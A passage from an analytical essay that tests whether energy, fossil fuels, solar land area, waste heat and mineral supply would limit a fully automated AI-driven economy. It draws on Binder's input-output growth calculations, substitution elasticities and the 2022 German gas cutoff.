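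The 16-day figure is therefore very uncertain, but if a lightweight film works, energy would not prevent industry from doubling every year even if the true figure were two months. Without such a film, the energy supply alone would nearly determine how fast industry could grow.

### Materials for a much larger solar supply

The world uses energy at an average rate of roughly 18 terawatts, and a petawatt is 1,000 terawatts. The table shows what Binder's system would need at three sizes, in millions of tonnes.

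| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,750 | 27,500 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Tin | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 at most |

Iron supply is not a limit at any of these sizes. Copper is not a limit at first, since the 18-terawatt system needs only eight months of present mine output. Nickel would take about 15 months of output. The first round of construction could therefore use mostly metal from existing mines, though other buyers would have to go without.

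Reserves of iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out much sooner, at 60 to 70 terawatts, which is less than two doublings from today. Binder points out that producers could extract iodine from seawater and that a film without caesium should be possible. But the comparison with reserves understates the problem with iodine, because the world produces only a few tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Even the 18-terawatt system would take decades of present output, so iodine production would have to multiply before film production could.

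At around 500 terawatts, the system would need more nickel and tin than current reserves contain, though exploration could add to those reserves. A bigger difficulty is that the whole system wears out within a year, so its metals must be recycled at least once a year. At one petawatt, losing just 5% of the copper in each round of recycling would mean replacing 44 million tonnes a year, nearly twice what the world now mines.

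Binder's system would need about 1.6 billion tonnes of copper to increase the world's energy use a hundredfold, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 20 billion. Their estimate is higher partly because their rough calculation sizes the solar supply at 3.6 petawatts, twice what a hundredfold increase needs. The rest of the difference is because they assume 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a typical figure for existing solar plants, while Binder's design uses 0.9.

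These last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 5.5 tonnes are per megawatt produced in full sun and the 0.9 tonnes are per megawatt delivered on average. Even at a sunny site, an ordinary plant averages only about a fifth of its full-sun output, so it needs about 27 tonnes per average megawatt. At that rate, a hundredfold expansion with ordinary panels would take about 50 billion tonnes of copper, ten times the amount in all known and suspected deposits.

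The true gap between the two designs is therefore about thirtyfold. An ordinary solar plant contains about a kilogram of copper per square metre of panel, and Binder's contains 24 grams. The design runs short cables at high voltage, cools the converter windings with liquid so thinner wire can carry the current, and uses aluminium for the long-distance line. Engineers could adopt some of this without perovskite film, so solar power could need less copper than the 50 billion tonnes implied by present designs.

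### How far fossil fuels would go

Fossil fuels return the energy invested in them within weeks, so they would be the fastest way to power the first years of an industrial explosion. But burning depletes them, and oil would run out first.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives two different estimates of how far the economy could grow before oil ran short. In the main text, a fourfold expansion largely exhausts the oil, while the appendix puts the limit at about twofold. Both start from an estimate that the world used about 500 billion barrels to build its present stock of buildings and equipment. Quadrupling that stock would take another 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the recoverable oil left, with none for driving, heating and making plastics in the meantime. The appendix includes those uses and estimates that it would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels to reach twice today's economy and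 2,500 to 3,500 billion to reach five times. Interpolating between these figures suggests that oil would run out when the economy was about three times its present size.

| Fuel | Recoverable amount left | Used to build today's capital | Largest economy it could build | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,500 billion barrels | 500 billion barrels | about 3 times today's | 1.5 |
| Natural gas | 790 trillion m³ | 38 trillion m³ | 8 to 10 times | 3 |
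| Coal | 9,600 billion tonnes | 130 billion tonnes | about 40 times | 5 |

The coal row makes the same allowance for other uses as Binder does for gas. It is the most generous of the three, because only about 1,050 billion tonnes of that coal are proved reserves, and much of the rest lies deep. Binder expects the capital needed per tonne to rise about fourfold by the time the economy has grown tenfold.

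The amount of oil is also uncertain. Nachtrieb and Smith use IEA figures that put the world's remaining oil resources at 6,160 billion barrels, four times Binder's total. That much oil could last for three doublings. Much of the difference is probably heavy oil and oil shale, which take far more energy and equipment to extract.

Each row also assumes that the economy keeps using the fuels in today's proportions. If gas and coal had to replace oil, they would run out sooner. Coal accounts for about 90% of the energy in Nachtrieb and Smith's total for fossil fuels and uranium. If coal were not used and demand doubled every year, the other fuels would run out in about six years.

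Coal-powered growth would damage the climate long before the coal ran out. The world now emits around 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. If that doubled every year, the first five years would release about 1,700 billion tonnes, close to the total from all fossil fuels burned so far, and would add roughly 0.8 °C of warming by the usual rule of thumb. The sixth year alone would release about as much again.

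Uranium would not help much. If today's reactors supplied all the world's energy and demand doubled every year, known uranium resources would last less than three years. Breeder reactors, which extract far more energy from the same uranium, would make it last much longer, but nuclear plants are large and slow to build. Construction began on just over 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025, about one-fiftieth of the solar capacity installed that year.

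Fossil fuels would be enough to get solar power started. Even with an energy payback time of 1.6 years, replacing the world's whole energy supply with solar would take about 1.6 years of current world energy consumption. With Binder's film system, it would take about ten days of consumption.

### Sunlight and waste heat

However fast solar capacity can grow, it will eventually run out of room. Nachtrieb and Smith measure the distance to such limits as k, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's energy use. If energy use grows at a rate g, it reaches the limit in a time k/g, after k/0.69 doublings. They calculate k = 9.1 for all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which gives the 13 doublings mentioned earlier. If energy use grew at 15% a year, as data centres' electricity use has recently, it would reach that limit in about 60 years.

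Nobody could use all of that sunlight, since most of it falls on oceans or never gets through the atmosphere. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a study of whether astronomers could spot solar panels on distant planets, assumes that solar farms yield 5.4 watts per square metre. It finds that panels on 8.9% of the Earth's land could give 30 billion people a high standard of living. Those panels would supply about 3.6 times today's energy use, a level that yearly doubling would pass in less than two years. Covering all the land at the same density would allow only five doublings from today's use. Binder's film leaves no gaps between rows and is more efficient, so with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line it could deliver about 26 watts per square metre, enough for two more doublings.

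Other energy sources run into the waste-heat limit. For a surface at 100 °C, Nachtrieb and Smith get k = 10.0, or 14.4 doublings. But their formula compares that surface temperature with −18 °C, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates. Starting from the average surface temperature of about 15 °C gives one doubling fewer.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) estimates that the Earth would warm by about 50 °C if non-solar sources supplied as much energy as the planet receives from the sun. Warming would reach 1 °C much earlier in the growth of that supply.

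| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solar farms on all land | 40 | 5.3 |
| 1 °C of warming from waste heat | 30 to 85 | 5 to 6.4 |
| Binder's film and batteries on all land | 200 | 7.6 |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 13.1 |
| Surface at 100 °C from waste heat | 11,000 | 13.4 |

The higher figure for one degree of warming comes from simple radiation physics. The lower one includes feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that make the planet warm more for the same heat.

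Solar power avoids part of this problem because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. But dark panels absorb more sunlight than the pale desert sand they cover, and the extra heat could roughly equal the electricity they produce.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits are too distant to prevent explosive growth this century, since people use only about 0.01% of the energy reaching the Earth. That is a good reason to think such growth could begin, but weaker evidence about how long it could last. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 35 years. With yearly doubling, solar panels would fill the land in five to eight years. A shorter payback time only means reaching these limits sooner. Binder's film, doubling every 16 days, would cover all the land on Earth in about four months, after which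 further growth would have to come from using energy more efficiently or collecting it in space.

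## How much mining and energy slow a fully automated economy

Besides energy, a growing economy needs steelworks, roads and machine tools, which in turn require metal, power and more machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds up all these needs and finds that, with full automation and today's production methods, the US economy could grow at a continuous rate of up to 0.79 a year, doubling every ten and a half months. Poorer ores hardly lower that rate, but giving up oil and gas lowers it a lot.

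### What an input-output table records

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into a table with a row and a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the ore, electricity and machining that go into each dollar of aluminium. The latest full table covers 2017, and Binder uses 398 of its industries.

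The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, his 1945 forecast of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result, but it was for an economy growing at an ordinary pace.

Calculating growth also requires data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Companion tables list these and how fast they wear out. To produce 10% more, a smelter first has to expand its furnaces by 10%, which it does once, and then has to buy 10% more ore every year.

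If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has only three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital

For many industries at once, this becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. The table A gives the inputs used up per unit of output, D gives the yearly replacements, and K gives the capital held. If every industry grows at rate g, the new capital needed each year is g times the capital in place.

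### A two-industry economy

Suppose an economy consists of mines and machine factories, and both use the same kind of machine. Each machine can either build one new machine a year in a factory or dig 100 tonnes of metal a year in a mine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| To produce each year | Metal used up | Machines held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of metal | None | 0.01 |
| 1 machine | 10 tonnes | 1 |

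A hundred factory machines build 100 machines a year. They use 1,000 tonnes of metal, which takes ten more machines in the mines. The economy therefore has 110 machines and builds 100 a year. Eleven of those replace worn-out machines and 89 are left for expansion, so

g = 89/110 = 0.81

No other mix of mines and factories can sustain faster growth. The factories run short of metal if fewer than one machine in eleven is in the mines, and metal piles up unused if more are. An economy that starts with the wrong mix can send new machines wherever there are too few until it reaches the right mix, and then grow at 0.81.

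The same holds for 398 industries, though it takes a computer to find the mix. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about tables of non-negative numbers, guarantees that one mix lets every industry grow at the same maximum rate. Economists call this rate the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

Now suppose the ore gets worse, and a machine in a mine digs only 50 tonnes a year. The factories need 20 machines in the mines instead of ten. The economy has 120 machines and still builds 100 a year, of which 12 are replacements:

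g = 88/120 = 0.73

Doubling the capital that mines need lowers growth by less than a tenth, because mines had only a small share of the economy's machines before the change. The table compares this hypothetical economy with Binder's results for the United States, where the multiplier applies to all mines and to oil and gas wells.

| Capital needed per unit of output | Invented economy | United States |
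|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The US rate falls a little faster. Working backwards, the two-industry arithmetic implies that mines and wells would hold about 12% of all capital in a US economy growing at its maximum rate. That is far more than the 1% of output that Binder gives for mining, mostly because of oil and gas.

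### What goes into the 0.79

Binder adds two industries to the government's tables, one for robots and one for computing. A $30,000 robot does the work of about four people because it hardly ever stops, and a server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. If labour were free, the economy could grow at 0.85 a year, and robots and computers at these prices lower that rate very little. If both cost ten times as much, the rate would be 0.46.

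The 0.79 figure assumes that plants run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. It would be 0.56 at today's running hours and 1.26 with no stops.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and basic metals nearly 7% instead of 0.6%. Demand for metal would therefore rise much faster than total output during the shift to this mix, and miners would reach poorer ores sooner than if demand grew only as fast as output.

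Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables, free labour and today's running hours. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data look wrong, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the US figure on these tables. China is an unfortunate omission because it does so much of the world's refining. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports finding no reliable Chinese data, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

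Trammell and Korinek similarly find, from economic theory, that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

### Metals and fuels separately

The US results look quite different when only one kind of mine needs more capital at a time.

| Where capital needs rise | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
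| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Stone, sand and other non-metallic minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

If every metal mine needed ten times as much capital per tonne, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.70 a year. Falling ore grades are unlikely to raise capital needs that much soon. For the first several doublings, Binder expects capital per tonne to rise by a factor of two to three for copper and the metals grouped with it, and by about 1.5 for iron and other ores. Binder estimates that together these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, though reading the loss off the table gives closer to 0.01. Either way, the doubling time gets longer by about a week.

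The data behind these rows are crude. The government reports capital for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so Binder has to assign copper mines and gravel pits the same capital per dollar of output. Even if copper mines needed three times that much, the effect on growth would be small.

Each figure is also for an economy where ores stay equally difficult to extract. In a real industrial explosion, ore grades would keep falling, so the maximum growth rate would gradually decline with each doubling.

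For oil and gas, a fivefold increase in capital needs lowers the rate to 0.58. This understates the problem with oil, which would run out after about one and a half doublings. Further growth would require replacing it.

### Growth without fossil fuels

To model an all-electric economy, Binder removes every purchase of coal, oil and gas from the table and has industries buy electricity instead. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. Electricity demand rises by 42%. Binder then breaks down the cost of each kind of power plant into steel, electronics, construction and other inputs that the rest of the economy has to produce. The costs for 2030 and 2035 are official US projections.

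| All power from | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.5 years |

Batteries slow growth more than solar panels do. At 2030 costs, adding four hours of storage lowers the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. If battery capital rose in proportion to the hours stored, 12 hours would lower the rate to about 0.25, a doubling time of a little under three years. That is probably too pessimistic, because some of a battery system's cost doesn't depend on how long it can run, and wind or nuclear power could cover part of the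 night.

Binder's summary gives a faster growth rate of 0.59 a year. It allows for average delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings, and it doubles the capital needed by mines and wells. This doubling of capital is meant to cover poorer ores and the switch to renewable power. That looks too optimistic, because it leaves the growth rate at 0.70 before delays, while Binder's own figures at 2030 costs are 0.50 for nuclear and 0.45 for solar with storage. The same delays would reduce these rates to about 0.44 and 0.40, or a doubling every 1.6 to 1.7 years. Binder similarly writes in a later article that, without fossil fuels and at today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

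People will also want to consume some of the output. If they reinvested only half of it, an economy running on solar power and four hours of batteries would take a little over three years to double. With 12 hours of batteries, it would take about five and a half years. Even the slower rate is several times faster than rich countries grow now, so Binder is right that energy costs alone would not bring growth back to a few per cent a year.

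### Starting from today's economy

These rates all apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. Binder therefore also calculated the fastest route from today's mix to the right one, using a simpler version of the tables with 71 industries. The calculation assumes that people keep consuming as much as they do now and that everything else goes into growth.

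Energy grows the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to divert to it, and power stations require a lot of capital. The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach each multiple of today's level, excluding construction delays.

| Energy output | Free labour, today's hours | Robots priced in, today's hours | Robots priced in, around the clock |
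|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes 2.4 to 4.3 years and the second takes 1.4 to 1.9, because by then the economy has most of the machine builders it needs. Construction delays averaging 0.3 to 0.5 years would lengthen the fastest first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. Binder's article also gives about four years for electricity to double, with a second doubling two years later. Demolishing surplus buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, since most of them are homes or are still in use.

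These times assume that the economy keeps burning fossil fuels in today's proportions. There is enough oil for one doubling, but hardly for two, so the switch to other energy sources would come in the middle of the transition and slow it down.

The metals part of the transition is harder to believe. In Binder's calculation, machinery and basic metals double within months, but US aluminium output took about 19 months to double even in wartime. Existing steelworks could run longer hours, and carmakers and builders could give up some of their metal. But new mines would take longer than a few months to open, so growth in the first year or two would probably be slower than the calculation implies.

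### Mines that have yet to open

The tables describe the mines of 2017, which worked deposits that companies had found years or decades earlier. At most, they include the cost of exploration, not the time it takes. Binder does add construction delays, but these depend on the type of asset being built and not on who buys it, so a mine shaft gets the same delay as a warehouse.

The six months in Binder's summary correspond to about a year of construction, because builders spend the money gradually and the average dollar is tied up for only half that time. Mines take two to three years to build on average, after a decade or more of preparation.

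In a later version of the calculation, each industry has its own delays, including an extra start-up delay for mines and other heavy industries. The growth rate is then 0.68 a year, close to the rate with the simpler delays. But Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory waiting and cuts start-up times to about a third of today's, and the calculation still leaves out the years before construction.

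The multipliers above can be used to estimate how much a longer wait for mines to open would slow growth. By the delay formula, paying for a mine T years before it opens slows growth as much as if the mine needed exp(gT) times the capital, where g is the growth rate. The estimates below apply this formula to all metal mines and assume no delays anywhere else.

| Delay for metal mines | Equivalent capital multiplier | Maximum growth rate |
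|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 years | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 3 years | 8 | 0.71 |
| 5 years | 21 | 0.61 |

A delay of 1.2 years is about right for a known deposit with permits in hand, and it barely slows growth. A five-year delay slows growth much more, but the economy would still double every 14 months. Binder's multipliers do not cover a ten-year delay. Extending the pattern gives a growth rate of roughly 0.4, though no company spends a mine's entire budget ten years ahead.

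A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar worry about computer chips. The reader thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be tricky, and that chips could plausibly become the main bottleneck, though probably not one that would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry that has them. But *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by someone who works on chip yields, suggests that AI could do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster without speeding up chip output very much.

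The table shows that Binder's reply would require a manageable amount of capital for mines, because metal mines hold only a little over 1% of all capital at maximum growth. The practical requirements are harder to meet. With a five-year delay, companies would need about 20 mines' worth of new capacity under way for every mine already working. They would also need that many suitable deposits and confidence that the demand was coming.

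### Trade and fixed recipes

Binder calculates the maximum growth rate by treating the United States as a closed economy, so every tonne of metal that American industry uses must come from mines and refineries like those in the United States. This is a fair way to describe the whole world, which has nobody else to trade with, but a poor guide to what would happen to one country that lost its foreign suppliers.

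Some of the missing industries are important. Mountain Pass was not separating rare earths in 2017, so the American tables cover almost no rare-earth separation. Binder models the robot industry as a blend of existing industries, with 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% cars and 10% electrical equipment. The blend uses rare-earth magnets only as much as those industries did in 2017, though a robot may need one in every joint.

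In the transition calculation, Binder keeps net trade at today's level, so all the additional output has to come from American plants. That is more realistic for the first few years, but it still assumes that foreign refiners keep selling as much as they do now.

Binder also assumes that each industry's mix of inputs stays fixed, which can make scarcity look worse or better than it is. It looks worse because industries in the model don't replace copper with aluminium when copper gets expensive. A reader similarly pointed out that commercial plants already produce oil from coal and gas. Binder replied that the oil limits describe today's production methods and that many substitutes exist.

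The tables can also understate scarcity, because the 2017 mix of inputs includes few of the batteries and magnets that an automated economy would use. And because the tables measure inputs in dollars, a metal that makes up a tiny share of costs has a tiny effect on the calculated growth rate, even if a factory can't run without it.

When Binder lets the production recipes change, the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Part of the gain comes from dropping offices and other things that only human workers need, and the rest from better-run plants, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and older production methods that use more labour and less machinery. Binder has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores and scarcer fuels at these speeds. Delays would certainly matter more. At 1.5 a year, each unit of capital committed to a mine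 three years early slows growth as much as 90 units available at once, compared with 8 in the table above.

The calculation also does not address whether anyone would choose to grow this fast. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder expects competition to push countries towards fast growth, because some country will eventually allow the robots and a state that bans them will see its neighbours get rich.

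Binder makes a similar argument about work that machines can't do. If people still had to handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Both replies are more convincing for factories than for mines. If one government rejects a robot factory, it can be built in a neighbouring country, but a copper mine has to be built where the deposit is and needs approval from the people who live there.

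## Whether a cheap input can hold back the whole economy

Mining is only about 1% of output, so a small shortage of mined materials would have little effect on the economy. Optimists argue that even a large shortage would hardly matter, because mining's share is so small. They add that scarce materials have never capped economic growth before, so they are unlikely to do so now. But the effect of a large shortage would depend on how easily manufacturers can manage with less metal and how long the shortage lasts.

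Mining's 1% share measures what people pay for minerals, and they pay little because minerals are plentiful. If minerals became scarce, their price would rise, and mining's share could rise too.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a precise version of the claim that small shares have small effects. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, applies to an economy with efficient markets. If industry i becomes slightly more or less productive, total output changes in proportion to the industry's sales as a share of GDP, λ:

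d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Here Y is total output and Aᵢ is the industry's productivity. The theorem holds because, in a competitive market, the price of a tonne of copper equals what the last tonne adds to output. If mines with sales of 1% of GDP became 10% less productive, total output would fall by about 0.1%.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, equal shocks to the two should do the same damage. That is plausible for tiny shocks but not for large ones, because shoppers can go to another store, while most other businesses stop without electricity.

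The theorem fails for large changes because the share itself changes. As copper runs short, manufacturers first give up the uses they value least, then more valuable ones, so each lost tonne reduces output by more than the one before. When inputs are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the others, the price rises faster than the quantity falls, and the scarce input takes a growing share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s. They estimate a loss of 0.23% of world output using oil's share before the shocks. Allowing for the rise in that share nearly triples the estimate to 0.61%, which is still small.

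They also note that firms within an industry are usually substitutes for one another, even when the industries themselves are complements. So if a copper mine's customers can buy elsewhere, losing that mine is much less serious than losing every mine.

### Tenfold growth without more minerals

A standard formula shows how much a large shortage could matter. Let M be the supply of minerals and X the supply of everything else, both set to 1 today, with minerals at 1% of costs. Output is

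Y = (0.01·Mʳ + 0.99·Xʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily manufacturers replace minerals with other inputs when minerals get more expensive. If the relative price of minerals doubles, manufacturers use 29% less of them per unit of other inputs at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 13% less at 0.2.

Now suppose everything else grows tenfold and mineral supply doesn't grow at all. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

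Y = 1/(0.01 + 0.99/10) = 9.2

At an elasticity of 0.2, r is −4 and

Y = (0.01 + 0.99/10,000)^(−1/4) = 3.2

| Elasticity | Output if all else grows 10 times | Output if all else grows 100 times | Limit | Minerals' share of costs at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 95 | None | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Almost 100% |

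Minerals start at 1% of costs in every row, so we can't use today's share to determine which row is right. At an elasticity of 0.2, the economy is nearly at its limit after the tenfold expansion, and more factories would add almost nothing. At 0.5, minerals barely limit a tenfold expansion but halve the output of a hundredfold one.

Estimates of the elasticity depend on how long people have to adjust. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies of how industries use each other's products over a few years, which find values well below 1 and sometimes very close to zero. For the carmakers that stopped production for lack of rare-earth magnets, the elasticity was near zero for a few weeks, but engineers can redesign the motor if they have years to do it. The elasticity should also be higher for a single metal than for all minerals together, because a common replacement for one metal is another metal.

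*Explosive growth from AI automation* criticizes people who expect bottlenecks for rarely saying how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. The table gives such numbers, but only for an economy that cannot mine more than it does now.

### What money can and can't buy

Mineral supply isn't fixed, because a richer economy can spend more on mining. Replying in the discussion under their note, either Davidson or Hadshar accepts that raw materials are probably harder to replace than standard growth models assume, but expects the economy to use some of its extra output to get more of them.

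The same example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose the economy has ten times today's resources and can mine as much as it likes, but each tonne takes ten times as many resources to extract. Even if manufacturers can't replace any minerals at all, output grows to

10/(0.01 × 10 + 0.99) = 9.2

The economy loses only 8% of what it would have had with cheap minerals. With Binder's multiplier of 3.3 for copper in a tenfold economy, it would lose about 2%. If each tonne took 100 times the resources, output would still grow fivefold. Skinner estimated that getting copper from common rock would take about 100 times as much energy as getting it from the poorest ore. High extraction costs would therefore reduce output far less than a fixed supply would.

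But extra spending can't open a mine that nobody has started building. Until new mines open, supply is close to fixed and the earlier formula applies. The next table shows output if everything else doubles each year while mineral supply stays the same.

| Years without extra minerals | Everything else | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.2 | Output, elasticity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
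| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

A one-year wait for new mines reduces output very little unless the elasticity is close to zero. With a three-year wait and an elasticity of 0.2, the third year's growth almost disappears. Most of the lost output would come back once enough mines opened, but until then the economy would have less to build them with. Stocks of metal would help in the first year, when substitution is hardest.

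A lasting difference in growth rates would be more serious than a single delay. If mineral output grew by 54% a year, as US aluminium output did during the Second World War, while everything else doubled every year, minerals would take half of all spending after about four and a half years at an elasticity of 0.2, and after about 18 years at 0.5. From then on, growth in the whole economy would slow towards 54% a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, this slowdown would come too late to matter, because an economy doubling every year would run out of land for solar panels well before then.

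A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that resource prices would "skyrocket" as soon as automated factories demanded more energy and raw materials. The reader also argued that mines take too long to open, and asked who would finance them if AI drove interest rates up. One of the authors agreed that high rates would raise costs, but replied that companies would have enormous revenues and could build cheaper, less durable equipment. Such equipment would help a factory more than a mine, where much of the money goes into shafts and earthworks that have to be finished before any ore comes out.

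### Has scarcity ever capped growth?

Davidson and Hadshar think sceptics need to explain why the future would differ from the historical record. Land is the obvious counterexample, as one reader objected. In 1798, Malthus thought Britain's farms could not possibly quadruple their output in fifty years. Roots of Progress notes that he wrote this just as the industrial economy was about to escape that limit.

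The reply to this objection narrowed the claim. For the past few hundred years, societies have spent only a minority of their output on obtaining new raw materials. If materials had capped growth, nearly all output would have gone into getting more of them, as in the lower rows of the first table. The share of output spent on materials is a good test of whether they were a hard limit in the past, but it gives little warning of a future limit because it can rise from 1% to 99% within a few doublings.

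The reader also asked how much evidence the record provides, and estimated that the world economy has grown 10,000- to 100,000-fold over the past ten thousand years.

A crude rule turns that into probabilities. If an economy has grown by n powers of ten without hitting a limit, and nothing else is known, the chance of hitting one in the next k powers of ten is roughly k/(n + k). With n = 4.5, that is 18% for the next tenfold expansion and 40% for the next thousandfold. Counting only growth since the Industrial Revolution, which makes n about 2.5, the chances are 29% and 55%. These figures should carry little weight against direct evidence about mines, but they show that a long record of growth doesn't rule out a nearby limit.

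AI-driven growth would also be much faster than past growth. At 2.5% growth a year, the economy gets about 50% larger during a mine's average lead time, and miners can keep up by opening a few more mines than they close. They have never had to keep up with an economy that doubles every year, so history doesn't show whether they could.

In the best-known test of scarcity, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that five metals, including copper, nickel and tungsten, would be cheaper ten years later after adjusting for inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid. The result depended partly on the dates. Simon would have lost the same bet on copper from 1999 to 2026, because its price roughly quadrupled after inflation. The world economy kept growing in both periods, so metal prices are a poor guide to whether materials are limiting growth.

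### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a better test, because economists published forecasts beforehand. Germany imported about 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine that February. In March, a group of economists estimated that a complete cutoff would cost 1 to 3% of GDP in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that it could destroy the country's prosperity. Chancellor Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

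Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany used about 20% less gas from July 2022 to March 2023 than in previous years, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. GDP still grew by nearly 2% over 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive products fell by up to 20%, but industry as a whole produced only slightly less. The feared chain reaction of factories closing because their suppliers had closed did not happen.

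The comparison isn't exact, because the forecasts measured losses against a Germany that kept its gas, and nobody knows how fast that Germany would have grown. The three economists had also helped write the lower forecast, so they were judging their own work. But as they point out, a 12% loss would mean Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is absurd. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that their prediction was right, but adds that it depended on good policy. The government had to let high prices reach the people deciding how much gas to use. The adjustment was still painful, with real wages falling more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

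Moll and colleagues explain the mild effect with the same kind of formula as above. If manufacturers couldn't replace gas at all, a 20% cut would reduce output by 20%. An elasticity of just 0.05 reduces the loss to 2.7%, so assuming no substitution would have overstated it about sevenfold. The formula for minerals also gives 2.7% when gas is set at 1% of costs, so the two cases are closely comparable. Hulten's theorem, which uses cost share alone, would have predicted a loss of 0.2%, less than a tenth as large.

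The German result is good evidence about a 20% shortage, but the losses grow quickly as the shortage gets worse. With the same elasticity of 0.05, halving the gas supply would cut output by 36%. If everything else grew tenfold and the supply of minerals stayed the same, minerals per unit of everything else would fall by 90%.

Germany also replaced much of its Russian gas with supplies from elsewhere, partly liquefied gas from the United States, and its manufacturers could import products that take a lot of gas to make. One country facing export controls on metals could do the same, but imports could not relieve a global copper shortage.

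### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the wider economic case for slow growth. They model production as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines. All the tasks are essential, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3. Total output then depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. If machines did some tasks infinitely well and those tasks made up a share s of costs, output would rise by a factor of

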